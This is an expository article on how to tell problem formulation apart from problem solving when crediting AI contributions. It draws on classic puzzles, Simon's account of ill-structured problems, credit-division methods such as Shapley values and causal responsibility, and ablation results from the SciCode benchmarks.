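# Separating problem formulation from problem solving when measuring AI contributions

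## What it means to formulate a problem and to solve one

When people work with an AI system, the result usually has several contributors. Choosing the question, putting it into a workable form and finding the answer may each be done by a person, a program or both. Problem formulation is the work of turning a situation or an interest into a definite task. Problem solving is finding an answer once the task and its test of success are fixed. The distinction matters for measuring what AI systems contribute to mathematics, science and software, because many tests give the system a finished task, while in ordinary research somebody has to produce the task first. A high score on such a test doesn't show how much of the whole job the system could do. How much it could do is relevant to the risk thresholds at which developers tighten their precautions.

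In the 1960s, computer scientists were already arguing about the division between formulating a problem and solving it, often over small puzzles. In one, which the philosopher Max Black posed in 1946, two diagonally opposite corners are removed from an ordinary chessboard, leaving 62 squares. The problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, can cover them exactly. There are an enormous number of arrangements to try, and a run of failures doesn't prove that the next attempt will fail. But every domino covers one black square and one white, so 31 dominoes must cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, which makes an exact covering impossible.

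The rules do not depend on the colours, so the puzzle makes equal sense on a blank grid. Suppose the grid is blank, Ada proposes colouring it like a chessboard, and Ben does the counting that leads to the contradiction. Who solved the problem? Ben completed the proof, but the counting was easy and there was little else left to prove after Ada's proposal. One could argue that Ada deserves nearly all the credit, despite having proved nothing.

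The history of the puzzle in computing supports that verdict only in part. In *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, McCarthy (1964) observed that the puzzle is easy to state in formal logic but that the argument from colours does not readily carry over. He conjectured that the puzzle would be very hard for theorem-proving programs, and it was for many later ones. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (Heule, Kiesl and Biere, 2019) describes how the puzzle is presented to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. The solver receives one variable for each place where a domino could lie and the condition that exactly one domino covers each square, but no colours. In a 2018 competition, no solver settled the 19 by 19 or 20 by 20 boards within 5,000 seconds.

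How much Ada's colouring helps a solver depends on whether the solver can count. Heule and colleagues explain that one could pass the colours on by requiring at least one domino on every square of one colour and at most one on every square of the other. On the ordinary board that means at least 32 dominoes and at most 30, which is a contradiction. The hint would not help solvers that rely on resolution, the rule of inference behind many of these programs, because the length of a resolution proof would still grow exponentially with the size of the board. It would make the puzzle easy for a program that uses cutting planes, a method that can add inequalities together.

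### The stages of the work

The puzzle is small enough to show each stage separately.

| Stage | What it consists of | On the cut chessboard |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Choosing which question to ask and where its limits lie | Asking about two opposite corners, or about any two missing squares |
| Representation | The objects, variables and notation that state the problem | Squares with colours, or squares without |
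| Decomposition | Splitting a task into smaller tasks and ordering them | Showing what every domino covers, then counting the board |
| Choice of a success test | Deciding what will count as an answer | Accepting a full covering or a proof that none exists, but not a long run of failures |
| Solving | Finding an answer to the fixed task | Setting 32 against 30 and drawing the conclusion |
| Checking | Applying the test to a proposed answer | Going through the proof step by step |

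The first four stages make up formulation, and any one of them can change the value of the result. For example, someone who asks the broader question of which pairs of squares can be removed from a board so that dominoes can still cover the rest gets a general theorem. On a standard board, dominoes can cover the rest exactly when the two missing squares have opposite colours.

Early work on representation shows how much of a problem's difficulty a good formulation can remove. *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (Amarel, 1968) reformulates the missionaries and cannibals puzzle five times, making it easier to solve each time. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank or in the boat. A natural first attempt tracks each person by name. Six people and a boat,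 each on one bank or the other, make 2⁷ = 128 situations. But the rules depend only on numbers, so it is enough to record how many missionaries are on the left bank (0 to 3), how many cannibals are there (0 to 3) and where the boat is. That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 situations, or 2(N + 1)² for N of each. With ten of each, using counts instead of names reduces the number of situations from more than two million to 242.

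Amarel then used the fact that the puzzle looks the same when run backwards in time, so a search need only go half as deep. Amarel also laid the situations out as an array, which showed a few critical positions, called "narrows", that connect regions where movement is easy. Solving the puzzle using only these positions involves at most 5 + k of them for a boat that holds k people, and takes practically no searching however large the party. By the last version, almost all the work had moved from solving the puzzle to formulating it.

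Amarel left the search for a better formulation to the solver. A separate translator would first turn the verbal puzzle into a crude formal version, which the problem-solving program would then try to improve. Amarel thought machines could plausibly learn to spot redundant conditions and symmetries, but wrote that very little was known about how a machine might choose the basic elements of a description. In an unfinished draft, *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972), McCarthy was concerned less with how easily a program could solve a given formulation than with whether it could start from the plain statement of the puzzle. This matters for measuring a system's contribution. If a program receives counts of missionaries and cannibals instead of their names, it has received part of the answer, and its success means less than if it had started from the original wording.

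### Why the boundary moves

In real work, one party seldom finishes formulating a problem before the other begins to solve it. The classic account is by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, whose *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists six features of a well-structured problem. First, it has a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply that test. Second, the starting point, the goal and everything between them fit into one space of possible states. Third, the moves from state to state fit into that space too. Fourth, that space, or a few such spaces, can hold anything the solver might learn about the problem. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the world, the description accurately predicts the effects of each action. Sixth, all of this takes a practicable amount of computation.

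Hardly any problem meets Simon's criteria for being well structured. Even proving theorems in formal logic does not, although a proof checker can test a proof perfectly, because a solver may bring in knowledge from outside the problem space it started with. Simon remarks that what people call ingenuity is generally this use of outside knowledge, and the colouring of the chessboard is a good example. On this account, problems in the world are ill structured and become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver.

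Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client gives a family size and a budget, but there is no definite test of a good house. The architect splits the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. When working on the heating, the architect remembers or looks up that it must keep the rooms at 70 degrees when the air outside is at five below zero. The heating problem now has a test that nobody stated at the start. Simon describes the overall problem as well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large". The order of the steps also affects the result. An architect who draws the facade before the rooms designs a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms. Someone who decomposes a problem therefore contributes to the product, even if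 they solve none of the parts.

A large organisation spreads the same process over many people. Simon quotes an account from the 1920s of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords stated the speed, range, armament and armour they wanted. Some fourteen departments then added requirements for engines, guns, torpedoes, wiring and boats. When requirements conflicted, conferences were held late in the process to decide which to sacrifice. The engineers who designed the machinery were solving the Sea Lords' problem and also setting one for the departments after them, so nobody was the sole formulator.

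Trying to solve a problem can also change the question. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), Simon recalls a student project of 1935 on public recreation in Milwaukee. A professor wanted to know how school boards and city governments worked together. Simon looked at how officials divided money between maintaining playgrounds and paying activity leaders, and expected from economics that they would balance the return on the last dollar spent on each. He found no sign that anyone thought this way, and on reflection he could not see how anyone could. The failed hypothesis led Simon to a question that neither he nor the professor had started with, how people decide when they cannot calculate the best choice, and he was still working on it 52 years later.

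Simon disagreed with people who conclude from cases like these that formulation is the only real work and the rest is routine. He used an argument from an earlier book with Allen Newell. If those people were right, someone given a series of tasks of the same kind would find only the first one a problem, since the same formulation would serve for all the others. But the later ones can still be hard. The argument refutes the extreme claim but shows little about how the effort is divided, and Simon conceded that much of it goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. He also didn't think the two kinds of work needed different abilities. The 1987 paper treats finding problems and inventing representations as further cases of the same search that chess players and physicians carry out.

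If Simon is right, formulating and solving differ only in their position relative to a task. At any moment, some things about the task are settled and others are open. Formulation settled the former, and solving works on the latter. The same work can be both, depending on the level. Designing the heating is part of solving the problem of the house, but it also includes formulating the problem for the person who sizes the pipes. The distinction is therefore clear enough to use once someone names the task and states what the AI system had when it began. Without both, the claim that the system "only solved the problem" or "formulated its own" has no definite meaning.

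More work on a problem does not always settle which success test to use. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called the problems of social policy "wicked" and argued that no one can describe them definitively, since a society with many values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. An architect can find out what the heating must do, but people disagree about what a fair housing policy must do, so whoever picks the test takes a side. Simon explains how a test comes into being, but not whose test should prevail.

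### Three questions about a contribution

Even with the stages separated, "how much did the AI system contribute?" can mean at least three things: who did a given step, who could have done it, or how much worse the result would be without a particular contributor. People easily confuse these questions, and the answer to one may not help answer the others.

Who did a step is a historical question, best answered from a record made at the time because memory is a poor substitute. Even for a discovery he made alone, a formula for word frequencies in 1954, Simon admits that his recollections are "sketchy" and that he has no scraps of paper to support them. With several contributors, credit may be hard to assign even when the record is complete. For example, Heule and colleagues found a second short proof for the chessboard puzzle. Wherever two horizontal dominoes lie one above the other, two vertical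 ones would cover the same four squares, so a search can ignore every arrangement that contains the horizontal pair. Ruling out this pattern and one other cuts the search so much that producing a proof for a 50 by 50 board took about a second. The researchers noticed these patterns while reading proofs that a modified solver had generated. That solver was not especially strong on the puzzle, and people recognised how the patterns could be used and wrote a tool to exploit them.

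Finding out who could have done the step requires a test of ability, with a statement of what help was available. Psychologists have run such tests with the chessboard puzzle. According to *Insight into the ten-penny problem*, more people solved it when Craig Kaplan and Simon made its crucial features more noticeable. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* cites an experiment in which chess players solved the puzzle faster than other people but did no better on a puzzle about coins. The ability to find a representation therefore varies with hints and prior knowledge, and success on one puzzle is weak evidence of ability on another. The historical record can't replace a test, because if Ada coloured the grid before Ben had a chance to think, nobody learned whether he would have thought of it.

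The remaining question concerns counterfactual contribution, which is how the result would change if one contributor's part were removed or replaced. Its answer can differ from the answers to the other two questions. Suppose Ben already knows a proof by the mathematician Shmuel Winograd that uses no colours. The top row of the cut board has seven squares. Horizontal dominoes fill an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. The same reasoning applies at each of the seven boundaries between rows, so the total number of vertical dominoes is odd. Applying the argument to columns shows that the number of horizontal dominoes is also odd. The sum of two odd numbers is even, but the board needs 31 dominoes. Because Ben knows this proof, he would have reached the same result without Ada, even though Ada did supply the colouring and was clearly able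 to.

If Ben knows no other proof, removing Ada destroys the result, but so does removing the only person who can count. Each then seems to deserve all the credit, a problem that formulas for dividing credit try to resolve. The size of the loss also depends on who, if anyone, replaces the missing person. Leaving the place empty and bringing in a competent colleague can give very different results for the same piece of work.

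The main kinds of evidence about AI systems help answer different questions. Usage logs, contribution statements and histories of disputed discoveries are evidence of who did what. Autonomy evaluations, which test what a system does without human help after someone has set the task, are evidence of what it could do. Trials that compare people working with and without an AI system measure uplift, the difference in their performance, which helps estimate what would have happened without the system for those people and tasks. People may therefore have chosen every research question in a log even though the system could have chosen them well, and they may still make most of the choices in a laboratory whose system scores highly for autonomous work.

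## How to divide credit when each contribution depends on the other

Some joint effects are easy to divide. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, considers a particle that accelerates under both gravity and electricity. Classical physics has a separate law for each force and the forces add, so it makes sense to ask which contributed more. Formulating and solving a problem seldom add in this way, because each is worth less when the other is done badly. For example, a strong solver achieves little with a badly posed task.

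To see the difficulty, suppose a laboratory has many vague research requests. A person or an AI system turns each request into a definite task, and a person or an AI system then solves that task. The laboratory tries all four combinations on comparable requests. The people who made the requests judge the results, so a formulator cannot raise the score by setting easier tasks. Suppose the success rates are as follows.

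| | Human solves | AI solves |
|---|---|---|
| Human formulates | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| AI formulates | 0.15 | 0.25 |

When a person formulates the task, replacing the human solver with the AI system raises the success rate from 0.20 to 0.60, a gain of 0.40. When the AI system formulates the task, the same replacement raises the rate from 0.15 to 0.25, a gain of 0.10. The second gain may be smaller because the system's formulations leave out conditions that matter to the requester, and human solvers sometimes notice the omission while the AI solver answers the task as written.

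The interaction effect is the difference between the two gains, 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for pairs of risk factors. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* gives it as R₁₁ − R₁₀ − R₀₁ + R₀₀, where each subscript shows whether a factor is present. Here that is 0.25 − 0.60 − 0.15 + 0.20. With no interaction, the AI system would have succeeded 55% of the time when doing both jobs, instead of 25%.

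The interaction is negative because AI formulation is counted as the change. Counting human formulation as the change gives +0.30 from the same four numbers, because human formulation and AI solving each add more when combined with the other. The minus sign therefore does not mean that people and the AI system work badly together. The sign can also depend on the scale. If the AI system had succeeded 50% of the time when doing both jobs, the interaction would be −0.05 in differences but positive in ratios, because the AI solver would have multiplied the success rate by 3.3 under AI formulation and by 3 under human formulation. Many statistical models of disease risk measure interaction in ratios, although the epidemiological paper follows Rothman and others in treating differences as more meaningful.

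Interactions are also harder to measure than simple gains. With 100 independent requests for each combination, the standard error is about 0.06 for the gain of 0.40 and about 0.085 for the interaction. An interaction half the size of this one would be hard to distinguish from zero.

Three common kinds of study would each report a different number for this laboratory.

| Study | What it compares or measures | Number it reports |
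|---|---|---|
| Assistance trial in which people set the tasks | Human solver against AI solver, with human formulation | +0.40 |
| End-to-end autonomy evaluation | AI system doing both jobs | 0.25 |
| Before-and-after comparison when the laboratory hands over both jobs | People doing both jobs against the AI system doing both | +0.05 |

All three numbers are correct. A manager who expected full automation to deliver the 0.40 uplift would overestimate the gain by a factor of eight. Someone who saw only the autonomy score of 0.25 would underestimate how useful the system is to a person who poses the tasks. A real before-and-after comparison could also mislead, because other things in the laboratory may have changed.

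### The Shapley value

Even with all four success rates, it isn't obvious how to divide the total change of 0.05 between AI solving and AI formulating. One rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It credits each contributor with the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the contributors could join. In the laboratory, the contributors are the two replacements of a person by the AI system, which can happen in either order.

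| Order | Change from AI solving | Change from AI formulating |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the solver first | 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40 | 0.25 − 0.60 = −0.35 |
| Replace the formulator first | 0.25 − 0.15 = +0.10 | 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 |
| Average | +0.25 | −0.20 |

The averages add up to 0.05, the total change. With two contributors, the rule gives each one its effect when it joins first, plus half of the interaction. AI solving gets 0.40 − 0.15, and AI formulating gets −0.05 − 0.15.

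For n contributors, the credit of contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and v(S) is the value that group S produces. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the example, v is the change from the all-human success rate of 0.20.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, set out four axioms that together allow only this rule:

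- Efficiency: the credits add up to the total value.
- Nullity: a contributor who adds nothing to any group gets no credit.
- Symmetry: two contributors who add the same amount to every group of the others get the same credit.
- Additivity: the credit for two results together is the sum of the credits for each.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, Shapley's own list has only three axioms because his efficiency axiom also covers contributors who add nothing.

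The axioms are judgements about fairness, and people can reasonably reject some of them. Doron-Arad and Mossel find additivity harder to defend than efficiency or nullity, because the values of two results may depend on each other. Symmetry rules out favouring one order over another, but a laboratory that had to automate solving before formulating might want to count only that order. That would credit AI solving with +0.40 and AI formulating with −0.35, which also add up to 0.05.

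The rule also requires a value for every combination, including those that nobody has a practical reason to try. The laboratory may see no point in having an AI system write tasks for people to solve. If it never measures the success rate x for that combination, the credit for AI solving, (0.65 − x)/2, could be anything from −0.175 to +0.325. The other three success rates are therefore not enough to determine even whether the credit is positive.

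Leaving a contributor out of a group also requires an assumption about what happens in its place. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine two self-driving cars that approach a junction in snow and crash because neither brakes. To measure each car's contribution, they assume that a car outside the group does whatever makes a crash least likely, which here means braking. Braking fails 20% of the time for the first car and 60% for the second. The chance of a crash is therefore 1 if neither brakes, 0.6 if only the second brakes, 0.2 if only the first brakes, and 0.12 if both do. The first car's responsibility is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second car's is 0.24. These add up to 0.88 because a 12% risk would have remained even if both cars had braked.

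In the laboratory, an ordinary staff member stands in for the AI system. If the stand-in were more skilled, the system would get less credit for the same work.

Doron-Arad and Mossel ask whether credit should also depend on other ways of reaching the same result. In the chessboard puzzle, Ben used Ada's colouring but also knew a proof without colours. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that any rule satisfying efficiency and additivity must ignore such alternatives, so Ada's credit for the colouring proof is the same whether or not Ben knew another one. The Shapley value follows this principle because it divides credit for the proof they produced. Removing Ada measures how much Ben needed her, so by that test her credit does depend on whether he knew another proof.

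Fair credit of this kind can also reward bad choices. Suppose a researcher can reach a result by a poor method that is entirely their own, or by a much better one that rests entirely on someone else's work. Any rule that satisfies efficiency, nullity and additivity gives the researcher all the credit for the poor method and none for the better one. An operator who wanted credit could then have a reason to keep their own weak formulation when the AI system offered a better one. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that dividing the value equally among everyone who could have contributed to any of the methods removes this incentive. But equal division violates additivity and gives the same share to people whose work nobody used.

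### What a joint result cannot reveal

Suppose the laboratory had only ever used human formulators with the AI solver, and observed the success rate of 0.60. Replacing the human solver with the AI might have added nothing, if the human would also have achieved 0.60, or the full 0.60, if the human would have achieved zero. The laboratory could not tell which from the observed rate, even with a complete record of who did each step, because neither shows for certain how the other combinations would have performed.

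Even all four success rates don't determine whether a contribution was indispensable in a particular case. Out of 100 requests with human formulation, the AI solver succeeds on 60 and the human solver would succeed on 20. If those 20 are all among the 60, the AI solver was indispensable for 40 of its 60 successes. If none of them are, it was indispensable for all 60. The rates therefore show only that the AI solver was indispensable for between two-thirds and all of its successes. A single figure requires a further assumption. For example, if the AI solver succeeds on every request the human solver could handle, the figure is two-thirds.

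Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) face the same problem with sequences of decisions in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. Several causal models can fit the same observations but imply different answers about what would otherwise have happened, so the researchers add assumptions about how chance enters the model. They test their method on a simulated clinician and AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. In one case where the treatment failed, they estimate that it would have succeeded with 82% probability if the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10 and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, instead of mechanical ventilation. About 46% of that effect came through the later decisions of the clinician and the assistant, and 54% through changes in the patient's condition. The method uses the Shapley value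 to divide the 46% between the clinician and the assistant. The researchers could be this precise because they had a simulator, and doing the same from the record of one real patient would require strong assumptions.

### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Another approach is to start from a single event and look for its causes. *Causes and Explanations*, by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, describes a situation with variables and with equations that show how each variable depends on others. It defines X = x as a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. First, X = x and the outcome both actually happened. Second, under some setting of the other variables, changing X would prevent the outcome, while leaving X as it was would preserve it. Third, the cause includes nothing unnecessary.

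The second condition deals with backups. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown, so by a simple removal test her throw made no difference. But if Billy does not throw, the bottle breaks only if Suzy does, so the definition counts her throw as a cause. A further requirement about the actual course of events rules out Billy's throw as a cause.

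Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. When a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 victory, each of the six winning voters has degree 1.

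Suppose a person gives an AI system a short hint, to colour the squares of the cut chessboard, and the system writes a complete proof. The system would never have found a proof without the hint, and the person could not have finished one alone. Removing the hint is enough to prevent the success, so k = 0 and the hint has degree 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, which rightly does not depend on the hint's length. But the system's work also has degree 1, so the degrees add up to 2 and cannot be shares of credit. The Shapley value gives each contributor one half, because neither achieves anything alone.

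If a colleague was ready to give the same hint, how much credit the first person to give it deserves depends on how one models the case. The same is true of Suzy and Billy. A simple model containing only the throws gives Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2. A more detailed model that includes which rock hits gives her a degree of 1, because one can hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit. If one rules out that setting as unrealistic because Billy's aim is perfect, her degree returns to 1/2.

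Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which is the degree of responsibility someone should have expected given what they believed beforehand. In a firing squad where only one of ten rifles is loaded and nobody knows which, the marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 for the death, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. The same distinction applies to credit. If an operator tries ten hints, confident that exactly one will work but not knowing which, the successful hint is decisive, but its expected degree of responsibility beforehand was only 1/10.

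Researchers still disagree about how to define actual cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposes a stricter version that allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, no single voter in an 11–0 victory is a cause of the win, but any six together are. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right, and judges them by their usefulness.

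Other researchers have applied causal models to decisions that people and AI systems share. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley-based methods tend to put more blame on whoever contributed more to the task. Their measure instead compares whole arrangements. The blameworthiness of choosing arrangement a over a′ is

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(failure under a) − P(failure under a′)},

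which they then discount for any savings in cost. They apply it to a system that makes decisions by itself unless it is unsure and asks for human review, and compare that system with people deciding alone.

In the laboratory, the AI system fails 75% of the time when it both formulates and solves the problem, while people doing both fail 80% of the time. Choosing full automation over an all-human process therefore has zero blameworthiness. When people formulate the problem and the AI solves it, the failure rate is 40%, and choosing full automation over that arrangement has a blameworthiness of 0.35. The measure is unambiguous once someone has decided which alternative the laboratory ought to have used.

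For individual failures, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin also apply a standard of conduct. If the AI system did not ask for review, they hold both the system and the designer of its review mechanism responsible, even when a human reviewer would have made the same mistake. This may be a sensible rule for accountability, but it does not measure what difference the system made.

### Shares of information

For the engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, the trouble with 1/(k + 1) is that it describes one known set of actions in a world without chance. Designers need to know how much a person will contribute on average over many uncertain cases. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define human responsibility as

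Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Z is the action finally taken, Y is everything the automated system observed, inferred and chose, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once Y is known. The ratio is 0 if Y completely determines the action and 1 if Y gives no information about it.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or not, while a person decides whether to fire. They assume a rational operator who knows how reliable the system is and has the same priorities as its designers. When the system is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, human responsibility falls below 20%. When it is more than three times as good, human responsibility is close to zero because the operator nearly always follows the system's advice, so a person can make every final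 decision and still contribute very little.

The measure fails in the case of the decisive hint. If the person always gives the hint, the system always succeeds, so there is no uncertainty to divide. If a coin toss decides whether the person gives the hint, the hint determines whether there is a proof. But the system writes the proof, so its output reveals the result, and human responsibility comes out as 0. Conditioning only on what the system had before the hint gives 1 instead. The weapon example avoids this problem because the person acts after the system, whereas a formulator acts before it and has already influenced the system's output.

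A share of uncertainty is also different from a share of benefit. Suppose the AI system attempts to solve every task in the laboratory and a coin toss decides who formulates it. Human formulation raises the success rate from 0.25 to 0.60, but knowing who formulated the task removes only about 9% of the uncertainty about success. That percentage would be the same if the two success rates were swapped, so that human formulation made success less likely.

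The ResQu measure also requires the probabilities of different actions and assumes they stay stable over time. Douer and Meyer acknowledge in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) that it cannot describe a single past event. For such events, they propose comparing three sets of beliefs about the world, based on the person's information, the system's, and both together. The person's share is D(both, system) / [D(both, system) + D(both, person)], where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

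Suppose Ada has the colouring but has not counted the squares, and she and the AI each start with even odds on whether the dominoes can cover the board. Together they become certain that it is impossible. Their starting beliefs are equally far from that conclusion, so Ada's share is one half, which agrees with the Shapley value. In a real case, someone would have to reconstruct what each would have believed alone.

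In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) define a related measure for text. The human contribution is I(x; y) / I(y), where I(y) is how improbable the output y is for the model without the person's input x, on a logarithmic scale, and I(x; y) is how much the input reduces that improbability. On 1,500 pairs of texts for which the measure showed a clear difference, it agreed with human judgements of which text contained more human contribution about 96% of the time.

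That agreement does not hold for problem solving. Suppose a hint makes a particular proof a million times more probable, which is about 20 bits of information, and the whole proof contains 1,000 bits. Under this measure, the person gets 2% of the credit, even if the system had almost no chance of succeeding without the hint. Most of the remaining information may be wording choices that did not affect whether the proof succeeded.

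### Whether a percentage can mean anything

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, an article on AI-assisted research in information theory, Tian and Narayanan (2026) argue against dividing credit by percentage. A percentage, they write, "lacks a stable interpretation unless the quantity being measured is specified". Counting hours can give a different answer from counting words or proof steps, and none of these counts necessarily reflects how original or important a contribution was. A short lemma, for example, may overcome the main obstacle to a theorem. Contributions can also depend on each other. A person may find a reduction that lets an AI system prove a lemma, which then enables the rest of a human proof. Tian and Narayanan conclude that a percentage split is extremely difficult to work out and also unnecessary.

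The laboratory supports their first point. When a human formulates the problem and an AI solves it, they succeed 60% of the time. There are at least three ways to assess the two contributions.

| What happens to a missing contributor | Human formulation | AI solving |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes its place, so there is no result (Shapley values) | 0.30, or 50% | 0.30, or 50% |
| The AI system stands in for the person, and the person for the AI system (Shapley values) | 0.20, or 44% | 0.25, or 56% |
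| The same stand-ins, replacing only one contributor at a time | Loss of 0.35, or 58% | Loss of 0.40, or 67% |

The second row divides the improvement from 0.15 (the rate when the person and the AI system swap jobs) to 0.60. The third row shows how much of the 0.60 would disappear in each case. Its percentages add up to 125% because each loss includes the benefit of combining human formulation with AI solving. None of the rows is wrong, but a reader told only that "the AI did 56% of the work" would not know that the figure depends on which row is used.

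A report can answer this objection by stating the counterfactual. For example, it could say, "On these requests, with the human formulations unchanged, replacing the AI solver with one of our researchers would lower the success rate from 0.60 to 0.20." Other people can test this claim, and its meaning is definite even though the contributions depend on each other, because it specifies which formulations the solver received. The number may change with a different researcher or a newer AI system, but that would be a different comparison.

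This reply works best for repeatable tasks with an agreed test of success. It does not show how original a contribution was, and it is hard to apply to long exchanges where each idea prompted the next. Nobody can rerun a single discovery under the other three arrangements with participants who do not already know the answer. For such cases, describing who developed which part, as Tian and Narayanan prefer, is more informative than giving a percentage.

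## Tests that change how much of the task is supplied

Testers can vary how much a person supplies in a benchmark task, but not in a one-off discovery. They give a model the same task with and without material written by a person, such as a list of steps, a page of background or a better notation. If the success rate rises from 30% to 50%, the material added 20 percentage points for that model on those tasks. Researchers call this comparison an ablation because it removes one component to measure how much the result depended on it.

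The difference is easy to misread. Suppose the tasks are puzzles like the cut chessboard and the extra material is a hint. "Colour the squares like a chessboard" supplies a representation, but "Colour the squares and compare the two totals" supplies nearly the whole proof, so much of the gain from the second hint comes from solving work the tester has done for the model. A model that would have thought of the colours itself may also do worse if a hint tells it to count dominoes row by row, which is a valid but longer route.

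Across 100 tasks, a hint that fixes 25 failures and causes 15 new ones raises the average score by the same amount as a hint that fixes 10 and causes none. Reporting both counts would distinguish the two cases, but a model's results vary from run to run, so the tester needs to run each task several times. A control condition in which the extra text only repeats the task also helps. Without it, a gain from reading the instructions twice will look like a gain from new information.

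### Scientific coding with and without the scientists' help

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with this kind of comparison built in. It contains 80 research problems from 16 fields of science, mostly taken from scripts that scientists use in their own work. Scientists split these into 338 subproblems, each of which requires writing one Python function. They also wrote background for the subproblems, and testers can include or leave out these formulas and explanations. A research problem counts as solved only if every part of it is correct.

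On the 65 problems reserved for testing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of the time, solved 26.0% of the subproblems without the background and 35.4% with it. The number of main problems it solved rose from three (4.6%) to eight (12.3%). All ten models improved, which matters because five extra problems from one model would be weak evidence alone.

In both conditions, including the one Tian and colleagues call the most realistic, the scientists had already chosen the problem, split it into steps, specified each function's inputs and outputs, and written the tests. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of providing the background. It can't show how a model would have done if it had to find the steps itself.

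Newer models do far better, and they still benefit a lot from the background. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) corrected the benchmark and tested five models from 2026 in both conditions. The models solved the following shares of the 64 remaining main problems.

| Model | With background | Without background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.6% | 65.6% | 25.0 points |
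| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5% | 51.6% | 35.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 57.8% | 20.3 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 78.1% | 46.4% | 31.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 68.8% | 40.6% | 28.2 points |

In 2024 the background added at most 7.7 points on main problems, and here it adds at least 20. Part of the change must come from the corrections to the benchmark. The older models also failed most problems either way, and good background helps little when a model cannot do the rest of the work, which is the interaction effect again. Supplying the background can even change which model scores higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved six more problems than Claude Opus 4.8 with the background and four fewer without it, but each figure comes from a single run, so the reversal may be noise.

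To find out what the background supplied, Hu and colleagues examined 31 subproblems that at least two of three models failed without it and passed with it. In some, the models could not rebuild a long derivation. For an array of nanoparticles held in place by light, for example, the three models wrote three different sets of equations, all of them wrong. In others, the models lacked a specialised fact, such as that the momentum transferred when light scatters straight back is 2k, not k. In still others, the models knew the method but made bookkeeping errors, and the background served as a check.

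The oddest failure was on a problem that gave a non-standard set of equations, which all three models replaced with the textbook version. Repeating the given equations in the background, at the point where the models had to use them, corrected the error without adding any new information. A single difference in scores therefore combines the effects of help with representation, missing knowledge, error checking and simple repetition, and only help with representation is clearly formulation.

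The corrections also served as an unplanned ablation. Hu and colleagues found 263 defects in the original 65 problems, of which 192 caused the tests to reject correct solutions. The largest group of scientific defects, 77 in all, were conventions that the task statement left unspecified but the reference answer assumed. For instance, the last step of a standard method for factorising a matrix can flip a sign or leave it alone. Both choices are valid, but the test accepted only one. After the team repaired the defects, the main-problem scores of twelve models rose by 53 to 70 points, more than any model gained from being given the background.

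Not all of that gain is due to formulation, since some defects were wrong reference answers or overly tight tolerances. But much of the reason for the low scores was how the problems were posed and marked, although for two years people had read those scores as a sign that models were poor at scientific coding. The defects were hard to notice because 150 of the 192 were recognisable only to someone who knew the physics or mathematics.

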